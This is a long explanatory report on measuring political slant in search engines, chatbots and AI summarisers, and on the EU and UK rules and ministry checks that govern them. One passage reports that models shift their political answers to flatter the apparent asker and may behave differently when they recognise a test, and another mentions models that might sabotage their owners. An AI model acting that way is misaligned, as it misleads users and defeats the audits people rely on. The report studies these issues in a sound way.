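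| Expert judgement | Include whatever a transport planner thinks matters | Experts may disagree, or share a slant |
| Informed users' choice | Include what the councillor would want after reading all 400 emails | Hard to observe, and people may prefer their own side |
| Swapped names | Treat the night-shift workers' complaint like the same complaint from office workers | Misses a slant that affects both versions |

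The summary that left out the night-shift workers' complaint could have passed the swapped-names test, because the program dropped every rare point no matter who made it. But it would have failed the informed-choice test, because the councillor would have wanted to know about the complaint.

Some researchers ask users whether a model's answers seem slanted. In work described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular language models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the resulting answers. But users rarely notice omissions, so perceived slant is only a rough guide to what informed users would choose.

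*Poli-Bias* (2026) swaps the names of countries in legally equivalent scenarios about international conflicts. Two models in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family rejected the premise for one country but not the other in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models tested. In those cases, someone who asked about only one of the countries would get either an objection or an analysis, and wouldn't know that the model answered differently for the other country.

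### Scoring a ranked list

An auditor of a search engine also has to account for the order of results, because people pay most attention to the top ones. Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to do this in *Quantifying Search Bias*. The auditor gives each result a slant score, averages the scores of the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, and then averages those averages to get the output bias. Subtracting the average score of everything the engine had to choose from gives the ranking bias, which is the slant added by the ordering.

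Suppose a search for the bus plan finds five pages. Pages that support the plan score +1 and pages that oppose it score −1.

| Place | Page | Slant | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transport authority | +1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Bus company | +1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Hospital union | −1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | Residents' group | −1 | 0.00 |
| 5 | Nurse's blog | −1 | −0.20 |

output bias = (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.33 + 0.00 − 0.20) / 5 = 0.43

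ranking bias = 0.43 − (−0.20) = 0.63

Most of the pages oppose the plan, but the list favours it. The first page carries 46% of the weight in the output score and the fifth carries 4%, because the first page is in all five averages and the fifth is in one.

Draws and colleagues used a finer scale, labelling pages in seven steps from strongly opposing to strongly supporting. They describe measures of whether a page's viewpoint affects its place, calculated at several depths in the list. By design, these measures don't account for relevance. The score would be the same whether the transport authority's page came first because it answered the question best or because someone had put it there to help the plan.

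### Two baselines, opposite verdicts

Kulshrestha and colleagues applied their measure to Twitter in December 2015, during a week with one Republican and one Democratic presidential debate. For 25 queries, they saved the top 20 results every ten minutes. They used the 8.2 million tweets they collected containing the search terms as the pool. They scored each tweet by its author's interests, from −1 if these resembled the interests of known Republicans to +1 if they resembled those of known Democrats.

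For the query "rep debate", Twitter's results had an output bias of +0.31, meaning they favoured Democrats relative to a baseline of equal time. But the pool of available material averaged +0.40, so the ranking had moved the results 0.09 towards Republicans. Both findings are correct, because the output score measures what readers saw and the ranking score measures the effect of Twitter's ordering. A regulator who "corrected" the ranking to match the pool would have made the results more Democratic.

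The two scores pointed in opposite directions for four of the 25 queries. Small changes in a query's wording also mattered. For "republican debate", another query about the same event, the ranking moved the results 0.26 towards Democrats. Sorting tweets only by retweet count produced similar ranking biases for most queries, so popularity could explain much of the slant without any political intent.

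The scores also depend on whether "Democratic" describes a tweet's author or its content. Results for "Donald Trump" leaned Democratic at +0.29, and every tweet in a random sample of those by Democratic-leaning authors criticised or mocked him. Scoring by author worked fairly well for strongly partisan tweets, where the author's leaning matched the content about three-quarters of the time or more. For mildly partisan tweets, the author's leaning was almost useless for predicting the content.

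### Ways to look inside

Auditors often use scripted accounts, which are programs that imitate a person typing a query and scrolling through the results. Many copies can send the same query at the same moment, so any differences in the results can't come from what was typed. But a scripted account has no real history, so it may never receive what the engine shows to a particular kind of person. Scripts also check only what their programmers thought to check. *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation* (2026) points out that researchers have rarely tried to detect bias in the suggestions that appear as people type, although these suggestions affect which results page people reach.

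Volunteers can donate a record of what appears on their screens, as the users of Robertson and colleagues' browser extension did. This captures personalised results and real queries, but it misses people who would never install the extension and much of what happens on phones. Because volunteers type different queries, the auditor also has to work out whether a difference in results came from the search engine or from the query.

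Paired queries differ in one detail, such as the name of a party, and are otherwise identical. They are easy to run and interpret, but the auditor has to guess in advance which detail matters.

A company can run experiments that outsiders can't, because it can give a random group of users a different ranking and observe what they do. It also chooses which questions to test and can alter the system halfway through, as Meta did during its 2020 election experiment on Facebook.

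Access to logs and code would remove much of the guesswork. Logs would show what each person received, including people whom no volunteer panel reaches. Kulshrestha and colleagues treated Twitter's ranker as a black box because outsiders can't inspect commercial engines. Code is less informative without the trained model. Twitter's published code gave the weights on replies and likes, but an auditor would also need the model to find out whose posts it predicted people would reply to.

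### Election searches on several engines

*The Matter of Chance* (Urman, Makhortykh and Ulloa, 2021) reports a controlled audit of six search engines. On February 26, 2020, six days before the largest round of American primaries, the researchers started 200 automated browsers on identical machines in Frankfurt. They avoided American locations because an engine might adapt its results to a state's politics. Each browser searched one engine for "us elections", "joe biden", "donald trump" and "bernie sanders". All the browsers searched at the same moment and wiped their cookies between searches.

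The engines returned very different results. Urman and colleagues compared two lists by dividing the number of results the lists shared by the number of distinct results across both. Two lists of ten that share five results score 5/15, or 0.33. For "us elections", every pair of engines averaged below 0.35 on the top ten, so two engines typically shared at most about half their results.

Identical browsers with nothing to distinguish their users also got different lists from the same search engine. An auditor who compared one Democrat's results with one Republican's could easily mistake this random variation for political personalisation. To avoid that mistake, the auditor needs to run many identical copies of the browser and measure how much their results differ.

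The clearest sign of slant came from Yahoo, where about 40% of the top 20 results for "bernie sanders" led to sites connected with his campaign, compared with 10% for Biden and 5% for Trump. On Google, mainstream news organisations dominated the results for all three men, but Sanders was the only one whose campaign site was missing. Urman and colleagues caution that they observed a single day and can't tell whether either pattern lasted.

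In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) used scripted accounts to send neutral queries, such as "who should I vote for", to four search engines and two chatbots. They did this in the week before the 2024 European Parliament election and again before the American presidential election. They counted the mentions of parties, politicians and issues in the answers, then compared the counts with several baselines, including opinion polls, past results and news coverage.

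In Europe, Google over-represented the radical right on every baseline. The radical right's share of Google's political mentions was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls, 32 above its previous election result and 17 above its share of news coverage. Whether ChatGPT also over-represented the radical right depends on the baseline, because it mentioned these parties more than polls or past results would predict, but not more than the news media did.

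In the United States, 83% of the issues in Google's results mattered more to Republican voters. Leaving out the economy, which nearly everyone cares about, reduced the share to 62%. The other three search engines were more balanced.

Many earlier audits, most of which scored the news sites Google linked to, found that it leaned slightly left or not at all. Both findings can be true. An article in a left-leaning newspaper that attacks a radical-right party counts as left-wing if the auditor scores the source, and as attention for the radical right if the auditor counts mentions. Damião and colleagues didn't measure whether mentions were favourable. They argue that visibility can win votes regardless of tone, but that may not hold for a party whose scandals fill the first page of results. They also collected only 205 chatbot answers, which is enough to detect large slants but not small ones.

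### Epstein's panel of voters

Epstein, the psychologist who ran the original experiments on biased rankings, has built what is probably the most ambitious volunteer panel. He told a Texas Senate committee in May 2024 that his group was collecting data from more than 14,500 registered voters in all 50 states. It had preserved over 90 million search results, video recommendations and similar items that normally disappear after a person sees them.

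A record of this kind is valuable because nobody can go back and collect last year's personalised search results, but Epstein's conclusions are much less certain. He said that Google was sending liberally biased results to liberals, moderates and conservatives in Texas, that YouTube was recommending liberally biased videos there at twice the rate expected by chance, and that Google was showing voter registration reminders to Democrats two and a half times as often as to Republicans.

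Deciding what is "expected by chance" requires a baseline. Damião and colleagues note that many widely trusted American news outlets count as left-leaning in the usual ratings, so a measure based on sources can reflect the make-up of the press rather than an engine's slant. The reminders are more worrying because they don't draw on a pool of sources. Still, a gap could arise without bias if the panel's Democrats used Google more often on the days when it displayed reminders, or lived in states with different deadlines.

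Epstein also said that search results had become steadily less biased in the six months after he announced the system, and that monitoring can stop the companies. But the news also changed over those months, and there was no unmonitored group for comparison. He was asking for $50 million to make the panel permanent, which is a good reason to let independent researchers score the same data.

### How many searches does it take?

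Suppose an auditor runs a set of searches about one party's candidates and a matching set about the other's, and records how often the top result is favourable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm, the auditor needs roughly this many searches in each group:

n ≈ 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the typical rate of favourable results and d is the difference between the groups. If p is near 50% and one party has a two-percentage-point advantage, n = 15.7 × 0.25 / 0.02², or about 9,800. Halving the difference quadruples the number of searches needed.

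The formula assumes that each search adds independent information. If each volunteer runs 20 searches, and results for the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the auditor needs 2.9 times as many searches (1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 28,000 per group. Using a script to fetch the same page 9,800 times gives the auditor information about only that page.

The arithmetic can test Epstein and Robertson's 2015 claim that regulators would find it impossible or nearly impossible to detect biased rankings. They argued that a manipulator would show those rankings only to undecided and impressionable voters, so regulators would see normal rankings on their own screens.

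Suppose 10% of users are undecided voters, and a manipulator gives half of them, or 5% of all users, results with a 20-point slant. If everyone else gets results with no slant, the average across all users is one point.

| Whom the auditor samples | Average slant | Searches per group |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators' own screens | 0 points | No number is enough |
| Random users | 1 point | 39,000 |
| Undecided voters | 10 points | 390 |
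| Only the targeted users | 20 points | 98 |

The slant is 20 times as large among the targeted users as in the whole population, so an auditor who samples only those users needs one four-hundredth as many searches. Even a poor guess about who is targeted helps. An auditor who samples undecided voters, half of whom are not targeted, still needs only 390 searches per group.

Epstein and Robertson were therefore right about a regulator who searches from an office, but not about one with a good panel. Under these assumptions, a representative panel of 14,500 voters would include about 1,450 who are undecided. One relevant search from each would give the auditor nearly twice as many as needed. Even collecting the 39,000 searches per group from random users would be possible, though expensive.

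Detection is harder if the auditor doesn't know which group to suspect. If the auditor tests 20 groups, a fair system will probably produce at least one false alarm at the usual threshold, and a threshold strict enough to prevent this raises the number of searches needed from 98 to about 187. A manipulator who targeted only 1% of users would reduce the average slant to 0.2 points, and a random sample would then need almost a million searches per group. If the company could recognise the panel's members and send them clean results, only logs or a whistleblower would help. Even a clear statistical difference wouldn't show intent because, as Epstein and Robertson point out, a company could attribute it to the ordinary workings of its algorithm.

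### The laboratories' own tests

AI companies have begun to publish tests of their models' political slant, partly under pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was promoting its neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up a campaign against "woke AI".

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a version of the paired-query method. The company gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as a request for an essay supporting Democratic healthcare policy and a request for one supporting Republican healthcare policy. The company then used its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether each model had helped both sides equally well.

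| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

According to the sample-size formula, when rates are near 95%, the smallest gap that 1,350 pairs can reliably detect is about 2.4 points, so the one-point gaps between the top models mean little. The test conditions also differed, because the Claude models had a system prompt telling them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96%, and that the company had asked three outside organisations to review how its models handle political conversations and free expression.

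When an AI is the judge, another judge might not agree with it. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of individual judgements, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. These figures overstate how reliable the graders are, because two graders who each call 90% of pairs even-handed will agree 82% of the time even if they choose at random. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most over Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded neutral but hadn't done what the user asked. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of political bias in 14 languages, also found that AI judges didn't agree reliably on subjective properties of an answer.

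OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) defines bias differently. The company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that ranged from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. A grader checked the answers for five faults, including one-sided coverage, personal opinions and language that inflamed the user's own view. The models stayed close to neutral on calm questions and showed moderate bias on angry ones, and the angry liberal versions had the most effect.

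OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. But most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were about politics, up to 1% of those could be biased and the estimate would still hold. Outsiders can't repeat this part of the test because they don't have the conversations.

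For an information chokepoint, the largest gap in these tests is that they don't measure whether the sources a model finds favour a side. OpenAI excluded web search because separate systems find and select the sources. Anthropic's 2026 update includes a test of search, in which its models looked for current information in response to 92% and 95% of questions about the American midterms. This measures only how often they searched. A model could write balanced essays on request and still summarise a one-sided set of pages.

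The result of an audit can also depend on who appears to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put standard political questionnaires to six models and varied only what the asker said about themselves. When the asker gave no identity, the models were closer to Democrats' answers on 70–77% of 500 questions that divide American voters. That figure fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

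When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models who was probably putting the unlabelled questions, 94% of the answers named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. Telling the models that the asker was a university auditor barely changed the results, as one would expect if they had already assumed someone like that was asking. More generally, a system that can recognise a test may behave differently during one. The usual left-leaning score may therefore describe how these models answer someone they presume to be an academic. An auditor who wants to know what they tell a conservative voter in Texas would have to pose as such a voter.

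## What rules and designs suit systems whose power comes from position?

Audits are easier when a company must open its logs to outsiders, and more useful when it must act on the results. Lawmakers have imposed these duties on only some systems. Some rules apply once a model is capable enough, judged by training compute or test results, and others once a service has enough users or market power. A small model that briefs six officials meets neither condition, so its safety depends mostly on the checks their office builds in.

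### Capability triggers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model for dangers, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to do so.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of text. Suppose a company trains a summariser with 3 billion parameters, about as many as Apple's notification model had, on 10 trillion tokens:

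6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²³ operations

That is about one fifty-fifth of the threshold, however many readers the summariser has. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include the number of users, so the Act isn't purely a capability rule. But those criteria are meant for models with a large market, which a tool inside one ministry doesn't have.

The computing used to train a model is also an unreliable guide to its ability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10²⁶ operations as its threshold, so a rule of that kind can miss some of the most capable models on the market. Thresholds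 also become outdated as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today could be trained below the EU's threshold in a little over two years.

AI companies' own safety frameworks rely more on tests of what a model can do. They set out how the company will respond once a model can, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. In 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, while OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. The Apple model that attributed a false report of a suicide to the BBC would still have passed a test for manipulation.

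Some safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) rely on the system's limited ability. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. That argument is reasonable for a model that might sabotage its owners, but it doesn't show that a summariser is safe when its readers have no other source, because a weak model can drop a warning at least as easily as a strong one.

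### Reach triggers

The strictest duties in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. Each must assess how its service could harm elections, media pluralism and public health, among other things, and reduce the risks. It must also pay for independent audits, give approved researchers access to internal data, and offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't profile the user. Because the threshold is based on the number of users, a platform above it has the same duties whether it ranks posts by counting likes or by using a frontier model.

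On August 31, 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT to the search engines in this group (European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties this brings. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, who are only part of the chatbot's audience there (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

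The rest of the chatbot may fall outside the rules. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, describes a user who asks for the names of the candidates in a local election and then discusses whom to vote for. In this example, the DSA should now cover the request for names but may not cover the discussion. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. Until the Commission or a court decides, it is unclear whether the DSA covers the part of the conversation most likely to change a vote.

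Google Search has had the same status since 2023, and its results include AI Overviews. In the first week of the DSA's new data-access rules, AlgorithmWatch asked for figures on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop at the summary. Italy's communications regulator has asked the Commission to assess whether the summaries breach the DSA, after newspaper publishers complained.

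The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which targets market power, bans designated "gatekeepers" from ranking their own services above similar ones from other companies. On July 23, the European Commission found in *Case DMA.100193* (2026) that Google Search had broken this ban. According to Rijo (2026), *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, the fine was €460 million and the decision covered nine services, from flight comparison to solitaire. The Commission asked whether Google offered a service distinct from search, whether others offered similar services that also appeared in the results, and whether Google treated its own better.

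That finding did not cover AI Overviews. Rijo argues that its reasoning could extend to any feature built mainly on licensed data instead of a search of the open web. The Commission is also investigating whether Google used publishers' content for AI Overviews on unfair terms (SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025)). ChatGPT has not been designated a gatekeeper, though Vermeulen and Lemoine think a designation no longer looks far-fetched.

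A ban on self-preferencing covers only bias towards the owner's own business. If Google put every page that favoured one presidential candidate at the top, the Commission would find nothing wrong by asking its three questions, because the candidate isn't one of Google's businesses.

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google in October 2025 as having "strategic market status" in general search. It has since imposed two requirements that mention AI Overviews by name. The CMA's *Publisher CR Notice*, in force since December 3, 2026, requires Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI summaries without losing their place in the ordinary results. Google must also attribute content clearly, give readers a clear way to reach it, and explain how it measures the summaries' factual accuracy, but the notice sets no minimum level of accuracy.

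The opt-out could create a slant that nobody intended. Suppose ten good pages discuss the bus plan, five on each side, and three of the opposing pages belong to newspapers that opt out. The summary now draws on five pages in favour and two against, although the ranked list below it is still balanced.

The CMA's *Fair ranking CR notice* takes effect on December 17. It requires Google to rank unpaid results, including those inside AI summaries, by "objective and non-discriminatory criteria". Google may not consider whether a publisher advertises with it or has opted out of the summaries. It must apply the same criteria to its own services as to others', except for up to six months while it tests a new feature. Publishers get 30 business days' notice of a ranking change they could prepare for, and 15 business days' notice of other significant changes that Google can explain. If 50 publishers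 send feedback about a change within 30 business days, Google must pass the details to the CMA.

| Rule | Trigger | ChatGPT | AI Overviews | Position on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | In force, with fines |
| DSA, strictest duties | 45 million EU users | Search function covered, chat uncertain | Inside a designated search engine | OpenAI's extra duties start by January 2027 |
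| DMA, self-preferencing | Gatekeeper status | No | No finding so far | Google found in breach in July |
| UK publisher requirement | Strategic market status | No | Yes | In force, except page-level opt-outs, due in March 2027 |
| UK fair ranking | Strategic market status | No | Yes | Starts December 17 |

German authorities have relied instead on liability, which applies to companies of any size. According to a report carried by Euronext, the country's media regulators decided to treat AI search engines and chatbots as content providers under German media law. In a separate case, a Munich court held that Google could be directly liable for false statements in an AI Overview because the summary was Google's own content. Liability for false statements gives a company a strong reason to correct invented claims of suicides and arrests, but it does little about a summary like the councillor's,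 in which every sentence was true.

The American federal government has rules on slant in the AI it buys. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) tells agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued instructions for writing these principles into contracts. A developer can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. The rule applies to any language model an agency buys, whatever its size, though agencies can make exceptions for national security systems.

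### Systems that fall between

| System | Capability trigger | Reach trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier chatbot with 150 million search users in the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Frontier model with 200 business customers | Yes | No |
| Simple ranker on a dominant search engine | No | Yes |
| Small model that briefs six officials | No | No |

Some rules depend on what a system is used for, which could in principle catch the last of these. The AI Act requires record-keeping and human oversight for listed high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets public benefits, but condensing reports for a minister isn't on the list. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the first of these duties won't apply until December 2027. The Act also exempts systems used only for defence or national security, so it doesn't protect the readers whose mistakes could be most catastrophic.

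American agencies must take extra care with AI whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions with significant effects. An official could reasonably argue that a briefing is only background reading, so the rule doesn't apply. British departments must publish a record of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. Those tools may include a summariser, but publishing a record doesn't test its output.

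Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that existing frameworks offer limited help when many institutions depend on the same model. They recommend safety thresholds based on capability, records of decisions, and buying from several suppliers. But they say the harms they describe don't require full automation and are already under way with current systems. If that is right, a capability threshold would come too late to prevent many of these harms.

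For a tool with few readers, dependence would be a better trigger for rules than the number of users. Dependence here means what those readers would decide, or fail to decide, from the tool's output alone. A regulator can count users from outside but can't easily measure dependence, so the office that uses the tool has to assess it.

### Changing what readers see

In the British ranking experiment, only alternating results from each side prevented a shift. Alternation requires someone to label every page, and it can push useful pages down the list. It also misleads when the evidence is lopsided. If 27 of 30 good pages agree, strict alternation gives the other three pages half of the first six places. Alternation did little when a one-sided answer box appeared above the list.

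Bias alerts warn the reader, with a banner or a label on each result, without changing the order of the results. In the British experiment, they weakened the effect but did not remove it. Epstein and colleagues proposed a browser extension to add these alerts in real time. However, the labels would need to be accurate. If software labelled each result correctly 85% of the time, and its errors were independent, only about 20% of ten-result pages would have no wrong labels (0.85¹⁰). Whoever runs the extension would also become an intermediary who could discredit a page by labelling it.

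In the experiment with product reviews, showing sources before the summary more than halved the summary's influence. But people use summaries to save time, and a councillor with one evening won't read 400 emails first. Showing three or four originals above the summary would be a compromise that takes less time to read, though a system that picks them badly could make the first impression worse. The British requirement for a clear way to reach the sources is weaker, since it helps only readers who already want to check.

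### Adding another route

A second intermediary can expose the first one's mistakes, as the direct sensor data did in the false missile alarms, but the benefit depends heavily on how independent their errors are. Suppose two summarisers each drop a vital caveat 2% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both drop it once in 2,500 cases. If the second drops half of the caveats that the first drops, both fail once in 100 cases, so adding the second halves the risk instead of cutting it fiftyfold. Someone also has to read both summaries and investigate the differences.

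Building a rival search engine costs much more than buying a second summariser. The EU has tried to lower that cost. *EU forces Google to open Android under Digital Markets Act* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU ordered Google to share search data with competitors and open its Android phone system to rival AI assistants.

Another approach is to let users choose who ranks for them. The DSA requires a feed option without profiling, and the social network Bluesky lets people pick feeds built by other users. But this doesn't help people who stay with the default, as about three-quarters of the participants in the X experiment had. Those who do choose may prefer a ranker that hides the other side, which is roughly what happened when researchers re-sorted tweets by people's stated preferences.

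The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has proposed a screen on which British users would choose a search service. *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* (Rijo, 2026) describes 12 slots, an unskippable screen in Google's Chrome browser, and a test drive of at least a week. The test drive may matter more than the screen, since far more Americans switched to Bing after trying it than after being asked to choose a search engine.

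The proposal is not yet a rule. The CMA was still analysing responses in late October, according to its *Google's general search services* (2026). In *KGI Public Comment CMA Google SMS Proposed Conduct Requirements* (2026), the Knight-Georgetown Institute objected that the original package didn't address the underlying causes of Google's market power. Trendacosta (2026) puts more faith in users, arguing in *Google Summaries Aren't About AI, They're About Lock-In* that people who understand how Google keeps them on its own pages can choose better services. That is true for people who know of the alternatives and care enough to switch.

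### Records, appeals and samples

Logging and reviewing changes to prompts and weights would address cases like xAI's, in which one person changed a chatbot's answers for everybody. The log should record who asked for a change, who approved it and what the old version was. The owner can also store a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters a single parameter. The hash doesn't show what a change does, so the owner also needs to run the old and new versions on the same test documents and compare the results.

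Review slows down urgent fixes, and publishing the prompt helps people game the system. A log is useless against a slant the owner approves, unless someone else can read it. The evidence for this measure is a few incidents, and nobody has measured how many bad changes a review prevents.

Appeals correct individual mistakes if someone notices them and complains, but few YouTube uploaders complained in 2020. The British fair-ranking rule requires Google to answer publishers who ask it to reconsider a manual action, such as a penalty imposed by its staff, and to offer dispute settlement to those it has manually excluded from the index. Readers have no equivalent, since they can't appeal the absence of a page they have never heard of. Appeals also take staff time, and a determined group can overwhelm the process with complaints.

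A human who samples the raw material can find omissions that nobody complains about. If the councillor had read 40 of her 400 emails at random, she would have had a 69% chance of seeing at least one from the 11 night-shift workers. For a 95% chance, she would have needed to read about 95, so sampling takes a lot of reading when the important messages are rare. Someone has to be assigned to do it and given the time, because sampling fails if it is optional, as when most senators didn't read the full estimate of Iraq's weapons that was available to them.

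### A ministry's summarising tool

Suppose a health ministry receives 1,000 reports a week from hospitals about faulty equipment and side effects of medicines. A small model condenses them into two pages for six officials, who decide whether to withdraw a product. The model is too small to trigger rules based on capability and has too few readers to trigger rules based on reach.

To work out what depends on the tool, the officials first list last year's decisions that relied on the briefing and mark the ones they couldn't easily have reversed. This list misses the worst failures, because a dropped warning leads to no decision. So they add every problem they heard about late and check whether earlier reports had mentioned it.

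They then ask how else they would find out about a problem. A hospital with several sudden deaths would call the ministry. But if a pump has failed once in each of six hospitals, no hospital sees a pattern, and only the ministry receives all six reports. The tool is a chokepoint only for the scattered faults, so the checks should concentrate on those.

A pharmacist could spend four hours a week reading 60 of the reports. If she picked them at random, she would have a 31% chance of seeing at least one of the six pump failures. Suppose the tool records which reports contributed to the briefing, and 300 reports, including those six, contributed nothing. If she picked all 60 at random from those 300, her chance would rise to 74%. If she recognised the problem in four out of five weeks when she saw a failure report, she would catch about 60% of warnings like this one in the same four hours a week.

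The ministry can use rough figures to decide which checks are worth paying for. Suppose the tool drops two important warnings a year, and one reaches the ministry by another route in time, while the other leads to £2 million in injuries and compensation. At £50 an hour, the pharmacist costs about £10,000 a year and saves an average of £1.2 million. A second summariser that costs £60,000 a year and catches a quarter of what she misses saves a further £200,000. If a missed warning cost only £500,000, the second summariser would save £50,000, which is less than it costs, and the ministry would do better to hire the pharmacist for more hours.

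All these inputs start as guesses, and the sampling gradually replaces them with data. But even if the pharmacist finds no serious omissions in 50 weeks, the tool could still be dropping an important warning in up to about 10% of briefings, given that she catches only 60% of such omissions.

The ministry might settle on these checks:

| Check | What it is meant to catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
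| A keyword rule forwards every report of a death or serious injury unedited | Serious cases that the model drops | Reports that use unexpected words |
| The pharmacist samples unused reports | Scattered faults | Distorted wording in the reports that the tool did use |
| Each hospital sees the sentence based on its report and can correct it | Distorted wording | Reports that the tool left out |
| Staff plant invented warnings in an old batch before each update | A new version that works less well | Problems unlike the planted ones |
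| Two people approve changes, and the national auditor keeps a copy of the log | A change by one insider | A slant that both approve and the auditor overlooks |
| Officials read the originals before a decision they can't easily reverse | A missing caveat | A decision that never comes up |

The keyword rule is much cruder than the model, but this helps because it fails in different ways. The Post Office did not want to discover that its own tool was faulty, and the ministry may not either, so the auditor keeps a copy of the log. The ministry doesn't need alternating results or bias labels because equipment faults don't involve opposing viewpoints. A ministry that summarised a public consultation would need to consider both measures, and its sampler should start with points made by small groups.

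### Objections to policing slant

Officials who regulate slant may impose their own. The executive order on "woke AI" requires neutrality but names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that models must not favour, and a later president could name a different one. Chinese content rules show how far this can go when no court or rival party can stop it. Even without a direct order, a company that faces DSA fines of up to 6% of its revenue may remove lawful posts to be safe.

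American constitutional law limits this danger for private platforms. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts by its own standards, and that a state can't interfere with those choices to promote "its own vision of ideological balance". The Court left open whether the same protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. The government has more freedom over what it buys, which may be why the American order applies to purchases.

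Rules about process reduce the danger but do not remove it. A regulator can require logs, notice of changes, access for researchers and a way to appeal without deciding what a balanced page looks like. Researchers who disagree about politics can then score the same data against different baselines.

Some critics go further and say that neutrality can't be defined, so nobody can enforce it. During the CMA's consultation, several respondents asked it to define "objective" ranking by standards that outsiders could verify. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) replies that the word's plain meaning is clear enough. It probably isn't, since the same list can be neutral if the standard is equal time but slanted if the standard is proportion to the sources. But the requirement also names things that Google must not consider, and those bans work without a definition of neutrality, much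 as a court can punish bribery without knowing the right verdict in every case. However, a ranking can still be slanted by something the CMA didn't think to ban.

The last objection is that a choice between intermediaries may be an illusion. DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, for example, take many of their results from Microsoft's Bing. Suppose the British choice screen offers 12 services with equal numbers of users, and eight of them rely on the same underlying model. Economists measure concentration by adding up the squares of the market shares, and the inverse of that sum gives the effective number of competitors:

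1 / [(8/12)² + 4 × (1/12)²] ≈ 2.1

Users would see 12 names but have little more than two independent systems, and a slant in the shared model would reach two-thirds of them. A regulator that wants real variety would need to know which model and search index each service uses. A ministry buying a second summariser should ask its supplier for the same information.
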